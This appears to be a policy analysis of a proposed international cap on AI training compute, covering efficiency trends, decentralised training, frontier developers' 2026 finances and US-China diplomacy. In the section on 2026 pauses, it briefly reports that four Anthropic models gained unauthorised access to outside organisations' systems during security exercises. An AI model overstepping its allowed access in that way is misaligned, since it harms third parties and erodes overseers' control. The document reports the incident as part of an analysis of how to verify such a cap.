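| Yearly fall in compute needed | Basis | Time until a fixed cap allows what once took 10 times the compute | Time until 10^24 FLOP is enough for Grok 4's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2.1 years | 5.7 years |
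| 6 times | Ho and colleagues | 1.3 years | 3.5 years |
| 10 times | Epoch AI's best guess | 1 year | 2.7 years |
| 16 times | MIRI, median | 0.8 years | 2.2 years |
| 60 times | MIRI, weighted average | 0.6 years | 1.5 years |

The times in the last column may be too long. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after Grok 4 and reached similar performance with roughly a fifth of the training compute, according to Epoch AI. A month is too short for methods to improve fivefold, so OpenAI's were evidently better to begin with. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that one developer may need up to 61 times as much compute as another to reach the same capability. The same cap would therefore let some companies train far more capable models than others.

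### Which rate would apply under a cap

MIRI's figure is for catching up with a capability level that someone has already reached. This is easier than advancing the frontier because followers can train a small model on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities with about 3% of its training compute. Developers under a cap could distil the strong models that existed when the cap began, but nobody could lawfully exceed the cap to train a stronger model to distil from. A cap far below existing models, such as 10^24 FLOP, would therefore probably weaken at the faster catch-up rate until developers reached today's frontier, and more slowly after that.

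A treaty could count the teacher's training compute, which most estimates of efficiency leave out, towards the student's total. Many businesses would then lose a cheap way to make a small model for their own use, because almost any model that learned from a frontier model would exceed the cap.

Researchers disagree about how fast frontier models would improve if training compute were frozen. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models have improved by about 0.55 units a year on their scale, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. They estimate that with training compute held constant, better methods alone would add about 0.3 units a year (range 0.1 to 0.5). On the central estimates, a cap would slow progress by a little less than half.

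The "secret sauce" study finds a larger role for compute. Over its sample period, the compute used to train frontier models grew almost 5,000-fold, while methods common to the whole industry became only 7.5 times more efficient. On a logarithmic scale, those methods account for about a fifth of the combined gain from the two. But the compute needed for more modest capabilities fell by a factor of up to 8,000. Both findings could hold under a cap, which would slow the arrival of new capabilities while the compute needed to reproduce existing ones kept falling.

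Some methods also help more as training gets larger. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared old and new designs trained with small amounts of compute. At 10^16 FLOP, a decade of progress may have improved efficiency only 20-fold, compared with the 22,000-fold that the 2024 estimate implies. Most of the larger gain at frontier scale came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Its advantage over its predecessor grows with compute. Epoch AI calculates a yearly gain of 2.23 times at 10^23 FLOP. At that rate, after 2.9 years, developers under a fixed cap could do what once took ten times the compute. However, the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so Epoch's figure depends on extending the trend 100,000-fold. The experiments also did not cover post-training.

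*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) works through an extreme version, in which better methods raise capability only as far as there is enough training compute to exploit them. Capability would then stop rising some time after compute did. The paper also offers another explanation for the evidence. Researchers may have developed methods suited to large scale because they expected ever more compute. A cap would give them a strong reason to look for methods that work at smaller scale, so past experience may understate what they could find.

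Better data may matter even more than better algorithms. Epoch AI's newsletter argues that developers have gained a great deal by filtering web text, writing synthetic examples and choosing material close to the tasks they care about. A cap on training FLOP would not restrict any of this unless it also counted the compute that produced the data.

### Gains after the main training run

Companies publish too little about post-training to calculate a reliable yearly rate, but Epoch AI has collected partial evidence. Early reasoning models, which write out their working before answering, achieved results on science and mathematics benchmarks that would otherwise have required roughly ten times the training compute. A 2023 study estimated that most individual post-training techniques improved performance as much as using 5 to 30 times the training compute would. These gains overlap, so multiplying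 them would exaggerate the total.

Ho and colleagues found that the rate of frontier progress almost doubled around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. Every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model, so reasoning models probably caused at least part of the increase. The evidence for the exact date is weak. When the researchers tested their method on simulated data with a steady trend, it falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average.

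Part of the gain from reasoning comes from spending more compute whenever someone uses the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that such methods improve a model after training. In an example from Scher's post, Qwen3-30B-A3B, from the Chinese developer Alibaba, outperformed a model the company had released 7.5 months earlier, with about a tenth of the training compute. But the newer model cost more to run because it wrote much longer answers.

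*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that 10 to 100 times more training compute can make a model about 10 times cheaper to use. If the tradeoff also works in reverse, a developer could offset a tenfold cut in training compute by spending 3 to 10 times as much on each answer.

The extra computing would be very expensive for a company answering millions of customers a day. Companies often train small models for longer than they need to so that each later answer costs less, and a cap would limit this saving. A government using a model on a few important problems could more easily afford the extra computing. Scher argues that running costs matter little for dangerous uses, citing a study in which AI systems broke into software for about $24 per success. His critic replies that cost does matter for the hardest tasks models can now do.

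A cap's wording determines whether it counts any of this. The draft by Scher and colleagues covers reinforcement learning but not the compute a finished model uses to answer a customer's question. A company could therefore run a compliant model on a question for an hour instead of a minute.

Aguirre's ceiling of 10^27 FLOP includes use, but like his speed limit, it depends on how regulators count. A trillion-parameter model that wrote 10 million tokens of reasoning for one problem would need about 2 × 10^19 FLOP, a fifty-millionth of the ceiling. But if regulators added up all of a company's answers, the half of OpenAI's compute that served users at the end of 2025 would reach the ceiling in about 33 days at 40% of peak speed.

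Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that agreements might eventually have to cover post-training and inference. Barnett adds in *The Closing Window* (2026) that if dangerous results require a lot of inference, they may be possible only on large clusters that inspectors already watch. Inspectors would then need to know both whether those clusters were training a model and what they were running for customers.

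### Training spread over several sites

New methods reduce the constant exchange of data that normally keeps a training run in one place. In DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), researchers have used up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of performance, which cuts the traffic 500-fold. Developers can also shrink each exchange by sending only the largest changes and rounding them heavily.

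Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish distributed training, in which a developer splits a run among several clusters, from decentralised training, in which volunteers contribute chips over the internet. Both could make large runs harder to detect and shut down, and could help a developer split its work so that each part stays below a legal threshold.

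*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest decentralised training run as of March 2026. The run trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet connections, with participants free to join and leave. By the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, it used about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly half of a 10^24 FLOP cap and a thousandth of the compute used to train Grok 4. The model did about as well as Meta's Llama 2 70B, a conventionally trained model from 2023, scoring better on some tests and worse on others.

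About 20 participants joined the run at a time, each with eight Nvidia B200 chips, according to *ImportAI 449*. By the ratio in the American export rule, eight B200s equal about 18 H100s, just above the 16 H100-equivalents that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored. A group of slightly smaller clusters could therefore have carried out the same run without any of them being large enough to declare.

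Training across several sites requires fewer compromises when the sites are better connected. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a test in which a 12-billion-parameter model trained across four American regions matched one trained in a single data centre. The links carried 2 to 5 gigabits a second, and the method needed 236 times less capacity than ordinary training. The model was small by commercial standards, so the test does not show that a frontier model trained this way would do as well.

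Epoch AI estimates that decentralised runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. At that rate, a decentralised run would have passed 10^24 FLOP within about three months of Covenant-72B and would pass 10^27 within about two and a half years of it. Epoch AI doubts that volunteers can find enough chips to match the frontier this decade. It compares them with Folding@home, a network of computers lent by volunteers for medical research, which at its peak could have performed about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. It also compares them with Bitcoin, whose computing equipment and buildings are worth about $30 billion. The same investment in AI would be enough for a run of about 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

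Those limits apply to volunteers. A government that already owns the chips would not face them, and would mainly lose efficiency by splitting a run across sites. Going from one site to eight has the same effect as cutting compute by a factor of 1.5, and Epoch AI's rough extrapolation to 10,000 sites is a sixfold loss. On the same trend, 20 sites would lose a factor of about 1.8. Splitting 100,000 H100s among 20 hidden sites would stretch a run equivalent to 10^27 FLOP from 289 days to about 520. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, they would make up for that loss in a little over six months.

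Cloud companies are linking very large data centres for lawful reasons, so heavy traffic between sites is not good evidence of a violation. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the size at which monitoring starts, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious transfers. Each measure would affect lawful users. A memory limit could stop a small firm from running a large model on its own machines, and internet providers would have to examine the traffic of customers who encrypt it for good reasons.

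### What it would cost to keep a cap effective

The most direct response is to lower the cap as methods improve. Scher and colleagues would let the parties change their thresholds after the agreement begins. To keep the most capable lawful model from improving, the parties would have to lower a cap of 10^27 FLOP to 10^24 after 6.3 years if efficiency tripled every year, or after 1.7 years if it rose 60-fold every year. Hidden clusters would also be much harder to find with the cap at 10^24.

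If officials guessed the rate correctly, companies could keep making products as capable as before, but could not improve them through training. The uncertainty makes a wrong guess likely. Suppose officials divided the cap by 60 each year while methods improved only threefold. After two years, the cap would be 400 times too low, and companies might be unable to replace an ageing product with one equally good. If officials lowered the cap too slowly, it would allow models far more capable than intended. They could review the cap each year instead of fixing a schedule, but companies planning a data centre would then not know how large a model they could lawfully train in it.

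A cap may also slow the progress that weakens it, because developers often need large experiments to discover which methods work. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good in small tests and fail in large ones. Conversely, reasoning training might have seemed useless on a model as weak as GPT-2. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would rule out much of this testing. A cap of 10^27 would still allow experiments at 10^24, and a company could run a thousand of them with the compute of one run at the cap. Slower discovery would also hurt customers, because better methods make existing services cheaper and new models more capable.

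Barnett thinks governments would need some limits on research if they wanted to restrain AI for more than a few months. Scher and colleagues propose one such limit, a ban on efficiency research. Because few people can advance the frontier, inspectors could track them and interview them regularly. MIRI's *Summary* of its 2026 papers lists more than 20 ways of checking such a ban, including international search warrants and reviews of training code in which software does the first reading to protect trade secrets.

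Limits on research could be the most expensive response for customers. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites an estimate that better methods make a given level of AI performance about 3 times cheaper to use each year, after excluding the effects of competition and cheaper hardware. At that rate, a firm that spends $1 million a year on AI answers could buy the same quality for about $110,000 after two years. A ban that stopped all such work would remove this saving. A narrower ban might allow research on serving models and forbid research on training them, but techniques such as distillation fall under both.

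If AI systems learn to do AI research, limits on human researchers will be much less effective. The work would run as inference on chips the cap leaves free for commercial use. Barnett would have inspectors look for forbidden work, including AI research, or confirm that the chips run only approved models. Either check would extend to the small clusters that can run a model capable of AI research. A software company that uses AI to write ordinary code might have to show that it was not improving an AI system.

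## Conduct: whether governments and companies would accept the cost

A compute cap would require companies to give up products they could sell, and governments to give up AI systems they might want. Their actions in 2026 are some evidence of whether they would agree to that. Anthropic and OpenAI each interrupted some of their training, and Anthropic's chief executive called for the industry to slow down. The American and Chinese governments agreed to discuss the risks but accepted no limit on training.

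### The money at stake

Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 and had to publish its accounts. OpenAI is still private, so its figures come from press reports of what it told investors.

| Company | Period | Revenue | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.6 billion | Annual accounts, which must be audited for a listing |
| Anthropic | July to September 2026 | $16.96 billion | Company filing; quarterly figures are normally unaudited |
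| OpenAI | July to September 2026 | $10 billion | Unaudited, from an unnamed source |
| OpenAI | Yearly rate at the end of November 2026 | About $50 billion | Unaudited press report |

The Anthropic figures are from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) and The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The OpenAI figures are from The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). The two companies have historically calculated revenue differently, so the table allows only a rough comparison of their size.

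Anthropic and OpenAI both spend heavily to earn their revenue. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. OpenAI's operating loss for the third quarter was $10.9 billion, more than its revenue, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026).

Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. That is 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* puts the minimum payment to Google at $114.5 billion, with another $110 billion for Amazon and $44.9 billion for Microsoft. Anthropic owes most of this money whether or not it uses the capacity. But either side can cancel Anthropic's agreements with SpaceXAI, worth up to $120.5 billion, with 90 days' notice once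 an initial period ends in early 2027.

Other companies are raising money on a similar scale. Meta hopes to sell up to $95 billion of new shares, and SpaceX has a $40 billion deal to lease AI chips and servers, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026). These are plans and contracts rather than audited spending, but they fit Epoch AI's expectation that spending on AI chips and data centres would approach an annual rate of $1 trillion during 2026.

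A government considering a cap would also have to weigh its effect on the wider economy. The International Monetary Fund fears that if AI earns less than investors expect, share prices will fall, borrowers will struggle to repay debts, and suppliers will not receive promised revenue. A cap could cause the same losses if investors had been counting on better models.

### How much of the revenue depends on new models

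A cap would let companies keep serving their existing models, so their loss would depend on how much customers pay for newer ones. Models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. OpenAI's growth recovered as demand rose for its more recent models and its business products, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*.

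A cap would cost Anthropic less than 80% of its revenue, though, because customers usually move to the latest version when it comes out, and many would have kept paying for the old one if there had been nothing better. Some of the new models may also be older ones with more post-training, which a cap might allow.

The larger loss would probably come from lower prices. Morningstar, an investment research firm, estimates that the price of processing a given amount of text at a given level of performance fell 97%, from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in October 2026. Developers whose models anyone can download are only about four months behind the leading developers on average, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic and OpenAI can charge more than these rivals as long as they keep releasing better models. If a cap stopped them from doing so, the rivals could catch up within months and force them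 to cut their prices.

Demand for AI services could still grow under a cap. A Morningstar analyst told TechCentral.ie that even a 90% price cut would not reduce total spending on AI if usage kept growing at its current pace. Cloud companies and chip makers might therefore do fairly well, while frontier developers might lose much of what sets them apart.

Anthropic would have trouble meeting its obligations if its revenue stopped growing. At the third-quarter rate, it would take in about $68 billion over a year, and $69.8 billion of its commitments fall due within 12 months. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and has since raised about $79 billion from its share sale, so it could carry on for some time. But it made those commitments expecting to grow. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay by usage, and most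 of them can cut their spending at any time.

### What the companies stopped in 2026

Anthropic's prospectus describes two interruptions. The first followed security exercises in which four of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, because a test environment run by an outside company was mistakenly connected to the internet. Anthropic says it suspended certain cybersecurity tests and some higher-risk training for several weeks. In the second, it delayed the first large training run of a new frontier model by more than a month. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) says the company used the time to protect its models' parameters against theft.

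Investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus, so this account is more reliable than a press release. But a lawsuit would come long afterwards, and shareholders have no right to inspect what the chips were running. Anthropic also had its own reasons for both interruptions, since a thief could take its most valuable asset and a break-in by its models could bring legal trouble. The episodes show that a leading developer can postpone a frontier run for a month while still serving customers, but they are weak evidence that it would give up such runs for years.

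The cost of a short delay is probably bearable. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% between the second and third quarters, or about 14% a month. If all of that growth depended on new models, and a month's delay in training held back every later release by a month, Anthropic would earn about $0.8 billion a month less than otherwise. That is an upper estimate, since some growth comes from customers still finding uses for existing models. Under a permanent cap, the gap between actual and expected revenue could keep widening.

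OpenAI also paused training and shelved a planned release during the year. No law required either company to stop. OpenAI's annualized revenue did not rise in October or November, and its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its internal projections, but it is unclear whether the shelved release contributed.

The companies' promises have been less consistent than their accounts of particular pauses. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development. On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", urging the whole industry to slow down. He argued that "even an extra year or two" for safety research could greatly reduce the danger (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). He also proposed that outside evaluators work inside the laboratories. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive,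 Sam Altman, agreed with the essay and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators.

Such evaluators could help enforce a cap, because people working inside a laboratory would probably hear about a very large training run. But a company that invites them in can limit what they see. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the prospectus by a writer on AI, concludes that Anthropic will accept the evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic's central business plan is to use AI to develop better AI, and that the company says it will lose to rivals if it fails to do so.

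On the day the shares began trading, Amodei promised that "we will pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as safety required, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He added that the company would not give in to business or political pressure. The statement did not set a compute limit or specify who would judge when a model was safe. Anthropic's ownership does make the promise easier to keep. Its seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes, and a trust set up to protect its mission elects four of its seven directors, so outside shareholders cannot force it to train a model. Anthropic had also warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures might slow the company down, and they still paid $83 a share, above the $70 to $78 it had expected.

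Commercial interest can slow enforcement. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules. It keeps earning money from these customers while it investigates them. If a cap relied on cloud companies to report customers' forbidden training, those companies would have a similar reason to delay.

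### What the two governments have said and agreed

President Trump rejected a slowdown two weeks after Amodei's essay. After meeting President Xi Jinping in Washington, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead over China at one to two years and said a leading country should not open up its work to the other side.

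The two presidents did agree to start a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which the White House calls "super intelligence", and to set up a channel for communicating about serious incidents. The White House promised another exchange by November in a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count as serious or what each side would have to tell the other.

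By mid-November the channel was still not working. Officials were relying on direct contact between senior people, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the two sides would use their next meeting to work out how to warn each other of safety problems and share ways of testing advanced systems.

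Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). No written statement released after the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's foreign ministry said both presidents wanted to cooperate on AI, but it described no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI during the same visit. He and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

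Even if both governments keep to the military understanding, it restricts only how armies use AI and does not limit training. Vaynman and Volpe expected this kind of rule to be easier to agree on than limits on the technology itself. A working incident channel could be a first step towards a cap, because governments would need somewhere to raise suspected violations. But after two months the two sides had not got the channel running, and it requires much less of them than inspections would.

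China's public position is friendlier to international rules. Xi called for shared rules and technical standards at a conference in Shanghai in July, and in Shenzhen he said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). China gives up little by making these statements, since none of them commits it to limiting training or admitting inspectors. A country that is behind also has more to gain from a cap that stops the leader. Trump made a similar point in September when he accused China of wanting to halt American progress. Nobody can tell how sincere China's position is until it is offered a cap that would also bind Chinese companies.

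American policy could change. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called in November for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. She was responding to an essay in which Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that people might lose control of much more capable systems. A new Congress takes office in January 2027. But Democrats have so far signalled most clearly that they want stricter export controls on chips, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Those controls would restrict China, not American developers.

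### Commercial interests for and against a cap

The companies that would have to help enforce a cap have money in the companies it would restrict. Enforcement would require TSMC's production records and the cloud companies' logs. Nvidia, TSMC, AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet and Microsoft bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares in a private sale alongside its public offering. Amazon and Google each held stakes in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the offer price. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft also rent computing to Anthropic and resell its models, and that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue passes through their marketplaces.

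Companies in this position would have good reason to press for exemptions, as the chip sellers did with export controls. They might ask negotiators to exclude post-training from the count, or to exempt models for medicine and science. Each exemption could sound reasonable but would make it harder to tell a lawful training run from an unlawful one.

Developers may also want a cap if it binds their rivals. Anthropic warned investors that its safety measures could slow it down compared with competitors that do not adopt them, and a rule for everyone would remove that disadvantage. A cap could also save developers money, as the naval limits of 1922 did for governments. OpenAI uses about half its compute for research and development, and it might lose less money if no competitor could train a larger model. The saving would be smaller than that share suggests, because final training runs use a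 minority of that compute and developers would still have to pay for capacity they had already reserved.

The level of the cap would determine which companies gained. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, developers could keep selling existing models, but nobody could train a new one above 10^24 FLOP without an exemption. The owner of a model like Grok 4 would then have a product that no newcomer could lawfully match until training methods improved enough, which would take about 2.7 years at Epoch AI's best guess of the rate of improvement. A cap of 10^27 FLOP would hold back the leaders while smaller companies caught up. Established firms might therefore support a low cap that let them keep their current models and oppose a high one, even though the low cap is much harder to verify.

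Permitted commerce can give governments a reason to comply. A state that broke the agreement could lose imported chips, rented computing and foreign customers. If every AI chip were already switched off, the other parties would have no such trade to withdraw. American chemical companies supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because countries outside it would lose trade.

China's behaviour suggests that this benefit matters to it but may matter less in future. Its foreign and commerce ministries objected to the American rule of November 2026 on rented computing, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. But Bessent said China had ordered few H200s, the best American chip it is allowed to buy, because it is trying to build its own. Being cut off would hurt China less as that effort succeeds.

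The United States would be harder to punish. Its companies design the leading chips, although they depend on factories in Taiwan and South Korea and on machines from the Netherlands. In November it signed a declaration with nine partners, including South Korea and Japan, to stop theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. Governments are evidently willing to cooperate in tracking chips to keep them from a rival, but the same partners probably would not withhold supplies from the United States if it exceeded a cap.

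### The case against signing, and a reply

The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, supports talking to China but opposes any binding limit. Its *AI Dialogue with China* argues that a treaty restrains the countries that honour it and helps those that don't. It cites two cases. Japan openly left the Washington naval treaty, and the other powers found that they had planned their fleets around limits Japan no longer accepted. The Soviet Union stayed in the Biological Weapons Convention while secretly building a huge weapons programme.

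R Street expects both problems with AI, because cheating would be cheap and hard to detect. It says that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage, that counting a model's parameters does not measure its capability, and that lawful and unlawful research look the same. It also objects to putting the US Treasury in charge of the talks, since finance officials might accept technical commitments they do not understand. It prefers a crisis channel and voluntary norms.

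R Street's historical examples are weaker than they look. Congress built fewer ships than the naval treaty allowed, so the treaty cannot have been the main reason for the shortage. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, so it is evidence against unverified treaties but only weak evidence about verified ones. FLOP are also a fair equivalent of tonnage, because they can be counted in principle and are an imperfect measure of a model's capability, as tonnage was of a ship's fighting power. R Street's argument about detection is stronger, because nobody has yet shown that inspectors could establish what a hostile government's chips are running.

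Supporters can reply that a cap has to be compared with the alternative, in which a rival trains models of any size with all its chips. China has about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The top of the AI Futures Project's range for what China could hide, applied to the chips in existence in mid-2026, is about 434,000, or less than a sixth of that. A country that complied would also keep its data centres for commercial work, so it could resume training quickly if it discovered a violation. OpenAI alone could reach 10^27 FLOP in about 17 days with the chips it used at the end of 2025, running at 40% of peak speed. The supporters' reply depends on discovering the violation before the cheat has gained a decisive advantage.

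Negotiators could also begin with the parts they can check. Daley writes in War on the Rocks that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Each number reflected how much uncertainty that government would accept, rather than a technical calculation. The talks on a complete ban failed, but the two sides signed a treaty that year that left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspectors. A first agreement on compute could similarly cover only the largest training runs at declared sites.

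Even Daley's declaration scheme, which would let both countries keep training, offers little to a government that expects its lead to last. Trump said in September that the leading country should not open up, which suggests that he sees the American position this way.
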